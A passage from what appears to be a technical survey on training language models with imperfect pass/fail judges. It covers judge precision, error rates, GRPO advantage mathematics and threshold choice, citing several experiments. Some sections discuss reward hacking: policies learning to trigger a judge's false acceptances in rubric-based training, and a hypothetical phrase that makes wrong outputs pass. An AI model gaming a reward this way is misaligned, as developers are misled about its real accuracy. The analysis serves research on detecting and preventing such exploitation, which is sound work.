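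A single batch can contain both situations. Suppose the policy gets 90% of its outputs right on half of the prompts and 10% right on the other half. Over the whole batch, the base rate is 50% and 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 are correct, so a calibration check would show no problem. However, 74% of the outputs with that score answer easy prompts, and 97% of those are correct. The other 26% answer hard prompts, and only 31% of those are correct.

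The lenient judge's overall precision in this batch is still 82%, but it is 98% on easy prompts and 33% on hard ones. Nine in ten of its false acceptances are on hard prompts. Passes are also rarer on these prompts, and group-normalised advantages reinforce rare passes most strongly.

A capable judge may already lower its scores on hard prompts, in which case correcting for the base rate would count the difficulty twice. Developers can test for this by measuring calibration separately on easy and hard prompts.

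Precision did fall on harder problems when Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had experts re-mark a verifier's passes. The policy, Qwen3-8B, made up to eight attempts at each maths problem, and the verifier compared its final answers with a reference. Three people with PhDs in mathematics then marked 100 passed outputs from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group an output came from:

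| When a pass appeared | False passes, by experts | False passes, by a 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One of the first two attempts | 28% | 11.8% |
| Third or fourth attempt | 35% | 18.4% |
| Fifth to eighth attempt | 49% | 24.4% |

Because the verifier had already matched the final answers, many of these false passes were presumably right answers with faulty reasoning. The language model marked 1,000 passes per group, and its marks showed the same trend but at most about half as many errors. A developer who uses another model to check a judge could therefore notice that precision is falling but still think it is higher than it is.

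Rao and colleagues attribute the rise to the lower base rate on hard problems. For simplicity, they assume that the verifier's false acceptance rate is the same for every problem, although they acknowledge that difficulty affects it in practice. The experiment didn't measure the effects of the base rate and the false acceptance rate separately.

### Better policy or worse judge?

Precision can change because the base rate has changed, or because the policy has started to write different kinds of output, which has changed the judge's error rates. A developer can't tell from the policy's pass rate which of these is happening.

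If the error rates are known and constant, the developer can work backwards from the pass rate $\rho$ to the base rate:

$$\pi = \frac{\rho - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Rao and colleagues use a version of this formula that assumes perfect recall. Suppose the lenient judge's pass rate rises from 55% to 69% during training. The full formula gives a new base rate of 70%, up from 50%, and a precision of 91%. But the pass rate would also rise to 69%, and the reward curve would look the same, if the base rate stayed at 50% and the false acceptance rate rose from 20% to 48%. Precision would then be 65%.

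The formula can also show that a threshold is too low for a set of prompts. If only 12.5% of outputs pass the lenient threshold, the estimated base rate is below zero, because even a policy that is always wrong should pass 20% of the time. There is then no evidence that any of the passing outputs are correct. At the strict threshold, the same pass rate would imply a base rate of about 15% and a precision of 86%.

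Precision is just as hard to interpret when two judges train different policies. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using either a judge with 4 billion parameters or one with 30 billion. Each problem came with three tests. The judge read the program and predicted whether it would pass each test, without running any of them, and the policy's reward depended on these predictions. Plesner and colleagues then scored the policies by running the tests on 90 held-out problems, where the untrained model scored 0.487.

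| Source of the training reward | Peak score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 30B judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| 4B judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The policy trained by the 4B judge peaked early, after about 40 steps, and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges had a recall above 90% on the outputs of their own policies, but the 4B judge had lower precision. This may have held its policy back, but the comparison doesn't prove it.

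Plesner and colleagues caution against this because the two judges marked different outputs. The policy trained with the 4B judge wrote fewer correct programs, which alone would lower that judge's precision. Suppose both judges had the lenient rates, accepting 90% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones, and take each policy's final score as a rough estimate of its share of correct programs. Precision would then be 89% for the 4B judge and 97% for the 30B judge, even though they were equally good. For a fair comparison, both judges would need to mark the same outputs. The experiment also included only one run per judge, and a separate sweep of artificial error rates in the same paper can't separate the effects of the two kinds of error either.

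Even so, the 4B judge was probably weak. Its F1 score ranged from about 0.72 to 0.85. A judge that passes every program has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate $\pi$, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. Using the policy's test scores as base rates again, its F1 would be about 0.66 before training and 0.83 at the policy's peak. By this measure, the 4B judge did only slightly better than a judge that passes every program.

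### Evidence that error rates move

A judge's false acceptance rate can depend heavily on which model wrote the outputs. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers without a reference answer. Stronger models made mistakes that were harder to catch. On maths problems, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the incorrect answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difference isn't explained by the strong models failing only on the hardest problems.

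Case studies suggest one reason is that a strong model's wrong solutions often follow logically from a single early mistake, such as a missed case, whereas a weak model's tend to contradict themselves.

A rising base rate can hide this deterioration. Suppose that Qwen2.5-72B accepts every correct answer, and that the weaker model is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 80%. Precision would rise from 76% for the weaker model to 83% for the stronger, even though the judge had become worse at filtering out wrong answers. The answers it accepts would be 26 percentage points more accurate than the weaker model's answers overall, but only 3 points more accurate than the stronger model's.

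Zhou and colleagues found that judges recognised correct answers more reliably on easier problems, while false acceptances showed no consistent trend with difficulty. They suggest that judges often work out their own solution and compare it with the answer, so they reject correct answers when their own solution is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report from this study that judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Hard prompts can therefore lower precision by reducing both the base rate and recall. If the lenient judge's recall fell from 90% to 51% at a base rate of 10%, its precision would fall from 33% to 22%.

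These results compare different models, not one policy at different stages of training, and none of the models was learning from the judge's verdicts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on medical and science questions. A judge marked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by importance, that three stronger models all rejected.

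| Judge and subject | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise on medical questions. The damage also appeared on HealthBench, an outside set of medical conversations, where the 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the same judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

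The wrong share is one minus the precision of the new credits, so a change in the mix of outputs could also raise it. The policy might learn the easy criteria first, leaving mainly criteria it can't meet. This would explain the medical result only if the odds that a candidate for new credit really met its criterion fell by a factor of 2.9. The same fall under GPT-OSS-120B would have raised the wrong share from 15% to about 34%, but the share never went above 21%. The comparison is rough because the two policies learned different things, but it suggests that GPT-4o-mini's error rates got worse on the outputs its policy was learning to write, as would happen if the policy had learned to trigger the judge's mistakes.

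False acceptances don't always increase during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a policy trained to write code using incomplete test suites that let some wrong programs pass. The amount of reward given to wrong programs stayed flat throughout training. After 400 steps, the policy's held-out pass rate was only 0.20 percentage points below that of a policy trained on more thorough tests.

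The false acceptance rate can rise even when the amount of misplaced reward stays flat. If a policy writes fewer wrong programs but the same number of them pass, a larger share of its wrong programs is passing.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that learned judges lose accuracy as the policy changes. They treat this as a hypothesis for judges that see a reference answer, because most of the evidence comes from judges that don't see one and from settings other than reinforcement learning.

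### What a developer can hold constant

The simplest option is to keep the threshold fixed throughout training. The developer needs labelled outputs to choose it, but none during training. The error rates stay the same as long as the policy keeps producing the same kinds of output, but precision rises and falls with the share of correct outputs.

The label-free quantile rule, which fixes the pass rate, works badly for a policy that is supposed to improve. Suppose the developer always passes the top 36% of outputs, which is the strict judge's pass rate when 50% of outputs are correct. If 5% of outputs are correct, even a perfect ranking would give a precision of 14%, because there aren't enough correct outputs to fill the quota. If 80% are correct, more than half of the correct outputs would have to fail.

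A developer who wants to hold precision constant needs regular labels from a reference check. If precision is about 90%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 randomly chosen passes, and to within 3 points takes about 385. If precision is too low, the developer also needs labelled outputs with scores near the current threshold to find a better threshold.

Cai and colleagues used a similar method to estimate the opposite error, the false rejection rate. During training, they had a small language-model verifier recheck a random share of the outputs that a rule-based verifier had rejected. To track precision, a developer would sample passes instead. If 55% of a batch of 1,024 outputs pass, checking one pass in ten gives about 56 labels, so three batches would be enough for the 5-point estimate. The second verifier has to be considerably more reliable than the judge, or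 the second verifier's own mistakes will distort the estimate.

Labeling only the outputs that passed doesn't show why precision has changed. To calculate both error rates, the developer has to label a random sample of all outputs, including those that failed. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting these rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. This takes more labels as the policy improves, because incorrect outputs become scarce. When 80% of outputs are correct, finding 1,000 incorrect ones takes about 5,000 labels.

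Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no labels. They show the policy the marking criteria, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write the same answers without seeing the criteria. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped narrowing at around the time the panel's scores peaked, while the judge's rewards kept rising almost to the end of training. The gap can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it doesn't measure the judge's error rates or show where to set the threshold.

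A developer could also change the threshold on a schedule, though none of the ten groups of remedies in Gupta and Joshi's survey is a schedule of this kind. If only the base rate changes, the threshold should start high and come down, as in the earlier example, where it fell from 0.97 to 0.5. If the policy's mistakes also become harder to detect, the threshold may need to go up instead.

Starting with a strict threshold also reduces the training signal. If every prompt had a base rate of 5%, about 64% of groups of eight outputs would contain no pass at the strict threshold, compared with 12% at the lenient one.

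## What the training update receives from imperfect verdicts

A pass/fail judge can improve a policy only if correct outputs receive larger advantages, on average, than incorrect ones. If the judge's errors are random, a developer can calculate the gap between these averages from the judge's false-positive rate, its false-negative rate, and the share of outputs that are correct. The developer can then use the gap to determine whether the policy will improve, how fast, and which threshold would make it improve fastest.

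### From verdicts to advantages

Take a large group of outputs to one prompt, a share $\pi$ of them correct, and write $q$ for the share that pass. The derivation has four steps:

1. A correct output passes with probability TPR and an incorrect one with probability FPR. With rewards of 1 and 0, these are also their average rewards, so the gap is TPR − FPR = J.
2. The average reward of the whole group is $q = \text{FPR} + J\pi$.
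3. GRPO subtracts this average from every reward. Correct outputs now average $J(1-\pi)$ and incorrect ones $-J\pi$, so the gap is still J.
4. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, and the gap becomes $J/\sigma$.

At a base rate of 5%, the lenient judge passes 23.5% of outputs, so the rewards have a standard deviation (σ) of 0.424. Every pass gets an advantage of +1.80 and every fail −0.55, whether or not the verdict is right. Correct outputs average +1.57 because 90% of them pass. Only 20% of incorrect outputs pass, and the negative advantages of those that fail slightly outweigh the positive advantages of those that pass, so incorrect outputs average −0.08. This gap of 1.65 means that training favours correct outputs even though 81% of the passes are false.

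Rad and colleagues derive this result, as do El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Both papers also cover Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips step 4 and leaves the gap at J.

Dividing by σ also changes how much each prompt counts. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that, with a perfect judge, this division makes training maximise $2\arcsin\sqrt{\pi}$ instead of the base rate itself. That curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so a prompt with a base rate of 1% gets about five times the weight of one at 50%. With the strict judge, it gets three times the weight. The lenient judge removes most of the extra weight on such hard prompts, reducing the ratio to 1.2, because its false acceptances keep the pass rate above 20% however rare correct outputs are.

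### The direction and speed of learning

Rad and colleagues turn the gap into an equation for how the policy changes. Write $b = 1-\pi$ for the share of incorrect outputs. An average update lowers the log-odds of an incorrect output in proportion to $b(1-b)\,J/\sigma$, since a group teaches little when nearly all its outputs are of one kind. A small change in the log-odds then changes $b$ by $b(1-b)$ times as much. Together these give

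$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ counts updates. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction:

- If J is above zero, the incorrect share shrinks towards zero.
- If J is zero, there is no systematic change, only random drift.
- If J is below zero, the incorrect share grows until it takes over.

A policy that never answers a prompt correctly stays where it is, because $1-b$ is then zero.

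Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that training with any judge whose J is positive eventually reaches the same perfect policy, and the judge's errors only slow it down. As a rule of thumb, they say a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of updates needed.

They tested the change of direction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests graded eight programs per problem, and the researchers randomly flipped some of the results to produce chosen error rates. They applied no penalty for moving away from the original model. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems.

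| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The second row has the same error rates as the lenient judge. At a J of 0.3, accuracy reached 14.6% or 16.0%, depending on which kind of error was more common.

The equation predicts the direction of change correctly in every row, but it predicts the speed less accurately. At the starting base rate, it implies that a J of −0.1 moves the policy about an eighth as fast as a J of 0.7. In the experiment, the policy lost 12.6 points at a J of −0.1 and gained 5.8 at 0.7. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy writes longer answers, which the training software cuts off and marks as failures, pushing J down further. The runs were too short to show whether noisy and clean training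 end at the same accuracy.

### The threshold that the update favours

The equation implies a criterion for choosing the threshold, though this is derived from the theory and is not a published finding. At any given base rate, the threshold affects the speed of learning only through $J/\sigma$, or through $J$ alone if the algorithm doesn't divide by $\sigma$.

Without the division, the best threshold is the one that maximises J, and it stays at the same point on the ROC curve throughout training. The lenient threshold would be about 3% faster than the strict one at every base rate (0.70 against 0.68). With the division, the choice changes as the policy improves:

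| Base rate | Lenient J/σ | Strict J/σ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.65 | 3.01 |
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.87 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| 80% | 1.64 | 1.37 |

The strict threshold gives a much larger gap when correct outputs are rare, and the lenient one gives a larger gap once the base rate exceeds about 51%. J hardly differs between the two thresholds, so almost all of the difference in the gap comes from σ. At a base rate of 5%, the strict judge passes only 5.4% of outputs, which makes σ small and gives each pass more weight.

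At a fixed base rate, $J/\sigma$ is proportional to the Matthews correlation, the ordinary correlation between the verdict and the truth when both are coded as 0 or 1:

$$\phi = \frac{J\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}{\sigma}$$

It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one. According to El Mansouri and colleagues, it is also the factor by which random errors multiply the GRPO update a perfect judge would give. At a base rate of 5%, the factor is 0.66 for the strict judge and 0.36 for the lenient one. The lenient judge therefore trains the policy at little more than a third of full speed at that base rate, although its J of 0.70 might suggest 70%.

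The criterion can also be stated as a cut on a calibrated score. If P is the judge's current precision, passing one more output with probability $p$ of being correct increases $J/\sigma$ when

$$p > \pi + (P-\pi)\,\frac{1-2q}{2(1-q)}$$

When very few outputs pass, this cut is about halfway between the base rate and the precision. When half pass, it equals the base rate, which is also the cut that maximises J. When more than half pass, it falls below the base rate.

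For the strict judge at a base rate of 5%, the formula gives a cut of 33%. Only 5.5% of the extra outputs the lenient threshold would admit are correct, which is below the cut, so the developer should keep the strict threshold. At a base rate of 80%, 82% of the extra outputs are correct, which is above the cut of 77%, so lowering the threshold helps.

Each cut also implies a ratio of the harm done by one false acceptance to the harm done by one false rejection. The ratio is about 0.5 for a cut of 33% and about 3.4 for a cut of 77%. With random errors at the 5% base rate, one false acceptance therefore does only about half as much harm as one false rejection. The strict threshold is still better there because the policy produces 19 incorrect outputs for every correct one.

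The table shows how much the choice matters over a whole run that starts at a base rate of 5%. It gives the number of updates, found by solving the equation numerically, as a multiple of the number needed with a perfect judge.

| Target base rate | Lenient throughout | Strict throughout | Strict, then lenient from 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.82 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| 95% | 1.83 | 1.77 | 1.55 |

If the policy only needs to reach 80%, starting with a strict judge provides nearly all the benefit, and switching away from it later adds little. Switching helps more if the policy needs to reach 95%, because the strict judge's false rejections slow the last stage.

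A real batch mixes prompts with different base rates, and GRPO calculates σ separately for each prompt's group, so no single threshold can be best for all of them. According to the equation, a prompt with a 50% base rate improves about 13 times as fast under the strict judge as one at 5%. Much of a mixed batch's progress therefore comes from prompts on which the two thresholds perform nearly equally well.

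### Precision or J?

Gupta and Joshi note that some studies recommend that developers prioritise precision, while others recommend maximising J. They attribute the first recommendation to Plesner and colleagues, who now say that their experiments can't settle the question.

Maximising precision can favour a judge that passes almost nothing. If half of the outputs are correct, and a judge accepts 1% of the correct ones and none of the incorrect ones, its precision is 100%. But its J is 0.01, and its $J/\sigma$ is 0.14, a tenth of the strict judge's. Without division by σ, it would train the policy 68 times more slowly than the strict judge. In groups of eight, 96% would contain no pass.

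Maximising J has its own weakness. At a base rate of 5%, the lenient judge has the higher J but a precision of only 19%, and its gap is little more than half the strict judge's. Rewriting the gap in terms of precision shows how the two aims fit together:

$$\frac{J}{\sigma} = \frac{P-\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

Precision helps only to the extent that it exceeds the base rate, and the square root penalises a judge that passes few outputs. If the errors are random and the groups are large, a developer using GRPO should therefore maximise the correlation between verdict and truth rather than precision or J.

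### Small groups and identical rewards

Training uses groups of perhaps 8 or 16 outputs, and a group whose outputs all receive the same reward provides no training signal. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as $q^G + (1-q)^G$, where $G$ is the number of outputs and $q$ is the probability that the judge passes each one. At low base rates, the strict judge produces far more of these groups than the lenient one.

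*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a finite group's update depends on the actual standard deviation of its rewards, which is zero for a silent group. If $s$ is that standard deviation, the average gap is J times the mean of $s$, divided by $\sigma^2$. At a base rate of 5%, the gap in groups of eight is 1.43 for the lenient judge and 1.67 for the strict one, so the strict threshold's gap is only 17% larger, instead of 82%. With 16 outputs per group, the gaps are 1.57 and 2.19. At a base rate of 80%, groups of eight give 1.43 and 1.27, so the lenient threshold still has the larger gap. Small groups don't change which threshold is better at either base rate, but they make the choice less important.

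DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and samples replacements. Every group used in the update is then useful, even with the strict judge, but at a 5% base rate the policy has to generate 2.8 groups for each one kept, compared with 1.1 with the lenient judge. DAPO suits developers for whom generating outputs takes little compute compared with updating the model.

Small groups also add chance variation, which Rad and colleagues calculate shrinks with the square root of the group size. This variation is least useful on prompts that the policy never solves, because every pass is false. On such prompts, the lenient judge produces an update from 83% of groups of eight, and the strict judge from 15%. If the errors are random, these updates cancel out on average, but each one pushes the policy towards an arbitrary wrong answer. This is an extra reason to be strict on very hard prompts,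 and the average gap doesn't capture it.

Errors can also be shared within a group, as when a judge reverses every verdict in it. Every advantage then changes sign but keeps its size. Plesner and colleagues show that when this happens to a share $e$ of groups, the average advantage is $1-2e$ times the clean one. That factor equals J, with no extra loss through σ. Reversing individual verdicts at the same rate gives the same J but also pulls the pass rate towards 50%, which increases σ. With 10% of verdicts reversed and a base rate of 90%, the update keeps 80% of its strength if whole groups are reversed and 62% if individual verdicts are.

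The experiments by Plesner and colleagues agree with this. They reversed test results for 10% of groups or for 10% of individual programs, then scored the final policies with correct tests:

| Policy | No errors | Whole groups reversed | Individual programs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.884 | 0.883 | 0.863 |
| GLM4 9B | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.835 |

The last column comes from only one or two runs per model, and the rewards were shares of tests passed rather than single verdicts. With Qwen3 8B, reversing up to 20% of groups lowered performance by less than one point on average late in training, although the confidence intervals at 20% include losses of nearly three points.

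### A penalty for leaving the starting model

The claim that a judge's errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up ("rate, not fate") holds only without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, training settles where the penalty balances the reward. The judge's errors weaken the reward's effect, so the policy settles closer to the starting model.

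Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out how the success rate changes from one round to the next with a perfect judge and this penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues extended the formula to random errors. If $\pi_0$ is the starting base rate, $\pi^*$ the final one and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, their result can be written as

$$\log\frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*} = \log\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0} + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

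with σ taken at the final base rate. They prove that errors always lower the end point, but that it stays above the starting model as long as J is positive. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different model of the update, and add that the penalty prevents complete collapse when J is negative.

By this formula, a threshold can affect the final accuracy as well as the speed. Starting from a base rate of 20% with β = 0.5, the policy trained with the lenient judge would end at 92% accuracy and the one trained with the strict judge at 79%, because the lenient judge has the larger $J/\sigma$ once most outputs are correct. With β = 2, the penalty stops both policies early, at 34% and 35%. With a light penalty such as β = 0.04, both would end very close to 100%.

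El Mansouri and colleagues also trained small models on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, with random errors added to correct verdicts. They used Dr. GRPO with a penalty. Final accuracy fell steadily with J:

| J | False acceptance / false rejection | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | none | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 0.8 | 5% / 15% | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.7 | 10% / 20% | 69.4% | 59.8% |
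| 0.5 | 20% / 30% | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 0.3 | 30% / 40% | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 40% / 50% | 48.4% | 35.0% |

The drop in score varied greatly between models. On the harder MATH benchmark, a J of 0.3 lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by only 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B's by 27. Training stopped after a fixed number of passes through the data, so these results don't show whether the models would have ended at a lower score or reached the same score more slowly. A developer who knows the error rates can correct the update for them, as El Mansouri and colleagues and Cai and colleagues do.

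### Clipping

GRPO also clips its updates to limit how much one update can change an output's probability. Rad and colleagues show that when the steps are small enough, the policy never reaches these limits, so clipping leaves their equation unchanged to a first approximation.

The calculation is less simple for larger steps, because the upper clipping limit applies to outputs with a positive advantage and the lower limit to those with a negative one. A wrong verdict therefore changes which limit applies as well as the sign of the update. For this reason, Plesner and colleagues warn against treating a noisy update as a scaled-down version of the clean one. El Mansouri and colleagues ran their main experiments without clipping, and Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noisy rewards by about 6 points.

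Clipping may also help explain an exception to the theory. Among the results that Gupta and Joshi collect, random rewards, with a J of zero, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Clipping may have strengthened useful habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the test problems before. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, so the result is better evidence about one family of models than about judges in general.

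### Errors that are not random

The calculations so far assume that every incorrect output to a prompt has the same chance of passing. They also assume the same pair of error rates for every prompt, although each group's update depends on the judge's J for that group's prompt. A judge with an overall J of 0.70 can have a negative J on prompts where its reference answer is wrong, and the policy will get worse on those prompts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* criticises both Rad and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues for averaging over tasks. It cites an audit of two widely used sets of coding tasks in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted a wrong solution.

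J can fail to predict which of two real judges will train the better policy. El Mansouri and colleagues compared two reward models on GSM8K: the strict AceMath-7B-RM, with its J of 0.59, and a Llama-based model that had a J of 0.46 and accepted 22% of incorrect answers. AceMath also had the larger $J/\sigma$ at every base rate, yet it trained the worse policy in all three uncorrected comparisons:

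| Policy and algorithm | Trained with AceMath | Trained with the Llama-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | 52.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | 72.4% | 76.5% |

One likely reason is how the researchers measured the error rates. They made incorrect answers by changing numbers in correct ones, and a policy's own mistakes may be much harder to spot. Even with artificial errors, a positive J doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed it down.

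Persistent errors also explain an apparent conflict with the theorem by Dorner and colleagues. In the theorem, the judge's precision determines the best policy's accuracy, whereas under random errors both thresholds lead to 100% accuracy. Dorner and colleagues give each output a fixed verdict, so an incorrect output that passes once will pass every time, and the policy can keep producing it. With random errors, the same output may get a different verdict next time, so the policy has nothing to learn from the error. An AI judge that always gives the same output the same verdict is closer to the case with fixed verdicts.

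A small group of incorrect outputs can be enough to misdirect training. Suppose that 5% of the policy's incorrect outputs contain a phrase that makes the lenient judge pass them 95% of the time, while the other incorrect outputs pass 16% of the time. The overall false acceptance rate is still 20% and J is still 0.70, so checking these figures at the start of training would not reveal the problem. But outputs with the phrase pass more often than correct ones do, and therefore receive a higher average advantage. If they become more common, the false acceptance rate rises and J falls, becoming negative if they displace most of the other incorrect outputs. Gupta and Joshi point out that no theory yet covers such errors in group-normalised training, as one does for random errors.

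## Whether false acceptances harm training more than false rejections

Many researchers treat false acceptances as the worse error. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. A false acceptance reinforces an incorrect output, so the policy learns a mistake.
2. A false rejection only withholds credit from a correct output, so the policy learns more slowly but learns nothing wrong.
3. A developer should therefore put precision first and tolerate more false rejections in return for fewer false acceptances.

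Cai and colleagues write that false rejections deprive the policy of useful gradients and slow its training, while false acceptances reward patterns that the policy can exploit. Rad and colleagues warn developers that false acceptances are especially dangerous.

The first premise is true of a single update. Over many updates, random false acceptances do less lasting damage than persistent ones, because later verdicts never correct the persistent ones. The premise is therefore much stronger for exploitable false acceptances than for random ones. The experiments described below that injected errors all used random ones, so they did not test exploitable errors.

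The second premise doesn't fit group-normalised training, where an output that fails usually gets a negative advantage.

### What one wrong verdict does to a group

If three of the eight outputs in a group are correct and the judge gets every verdict right, each correct output gets an advantage of +1.29 and each incorrect one gets −0.77. If the judge instead rejects one of the correct outputs, the other two get +1.73. The rejected output gets −0.58, the same as the five incorrect ones, so the update pushes the policy away from a correct answer.

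If the judge instead passes all three correct outputs and one incorrect one, each passed output gets an advantage of +1 and each failed output gets −1. The false acceptance raises the incorrect output's advantage by 1.77, while the false rejection lowered a correct output's advantage by 1.87, so the two errors distort the update by nearly the same amount.

This balance changes with prompt difficulty. The table gives the gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect outputs in a group of eight.

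| Correct outputs in the group | No errors | One false rejection | One false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 | 0 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 1.54 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 7 | 3.02 | 1.98 | 0 |

When only one of eight outputs on a hard prompt is correct, rejecting it makes all eight fail and leaves no training signal. If the judge accepts the correct output and one incorrect output, about two-thirds of the gap between correct and incorrect outputs remains. On an easy prompt where only one output is incorrect, accepting it removes the signal because all eight pass.

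False rejections can often remove the training signal from hard prompts. When 5% of outputs are correct, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one correct output. The imaginary judge rejects every correct output in about 26% of those groups at its strict threshold and about 8% at its lenient one. If it accepts an incorrect output in a group where it rejects every correct one, the policy still gets an update, but the update reinforces only incorrect outputs.

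This doesn't yet show that false rejections are worse on hard prompts, because if only one of eight outputs in a group is correct, the judge has one chance to make a false rejection and seven to make a false acceptance.

### What a rule-based checker throws away

The best evidence on how much real false rejections harm training comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer more than 250,000 maths problems four times each. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, compared the final answers with the reference answers and rejected 226,000 responses that were in the right format. Two language models then re-marked these responses, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. People reviewed 200 of those 87,000 and found one mistake.

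The most common cause was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer. Formatting differences came next, followed by notation differences, such as writing a range as an interval instead of an inequality.

The 38.5% figure is the share of rejected responses that were correct. It differs from the checker's false rejection rate, which is the share of correct responses that were rejected. The model produced over a million responses, so if nearly all of those outside the rejected set were correct, the false rejection rate was only about 10%. The 38.5% is so high because the model got most of the problems right, which left few incorrect responses among the rejections.

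Xu and colleagues also looked at rejections during training. They trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 5,000 difficult problems, using the rule-based checker for rewards and eight outputs per problem. At every step, language models re-marked the same outputs without changing the rewards. On average, about 20% of the outputs were correct answers that the checker had rejected. Early in training, the checker found no correct output for 50% of the problems, while the language models found none for only 35%. Of every 65 problems with at least one correct output, the checker therefore rejected all the correct outputs for 15, or 23%, and the model could not learn from those problems.

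These training figures may be higher than a developer would see on an ordinary set of problems, because Xu and colleagues chose problems on which earlier models had low pass rates. If a rule-based checker produced those pass rates, the selection would favour problems whose correct answers the checker tends to reject.

The paper's remedy, TinyV, is a small language model that rechecks only the outputs the rule-based checker rejected. Adding it raised pass rates by up to 10% on a test built from hard-to-check answers. It also improved results on two standard maths benchmarks and made training converge faster.

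TinyV can only change the rule-based checker's fails to passes, so the combined system accepts at least as many incorrect outputs as the checker alone. A drop in false acceptances therefore can't explain the improvement. In this setting, recovering correct answers helped training more than any extra false acceptances hurt it.

The result doesn't show how a developer should weigh the two errors in general, partly because Xu and colleagues didn't report either system's false acceptance rate. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each update moves the policy further when the rewards contain no false rejections. But they prove no equivalent result for false acceptances, so the proof doesn't show which error harms training more either.

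### Equal J, different errors

In the coding experiment by Rad and colleagues, two judges had the same J of 0.3 but made opposite errors. One rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no incorrect ones. The other accepted every correct program and 70% of incorrect ones.

| Training reward | Problems solved | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 20.8% | 8.0 points |
| 70% false rejections | 16.0% | 3.2 points |
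| 70% false acceptances | 14.6% | 1.8 points |

The policy trained with false rejections did better, which fits the advice to put precision first. But the difference is small compared with the difference in precision. The judge that made only false rejections had 100% precision, while the other had about 17% at the starting base rate of 12.8%. The resulting policies were about eight problems apart on a 594-problem test, averaged over five runs. Even with perfect precision, the better policy made only 40% of the gain that clean rewards produced.

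Rad and colleagues say that their theory supports this order, but the predictions they cite, which are for the end of training, support the opposite order. The theory predicts that the share of incorrect outputs eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the number of updates, if the judge makes no false rejections, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if it makes some. A judge that makes only false acceptances would therefore eventually train the policy faster than one that makes false rejections.

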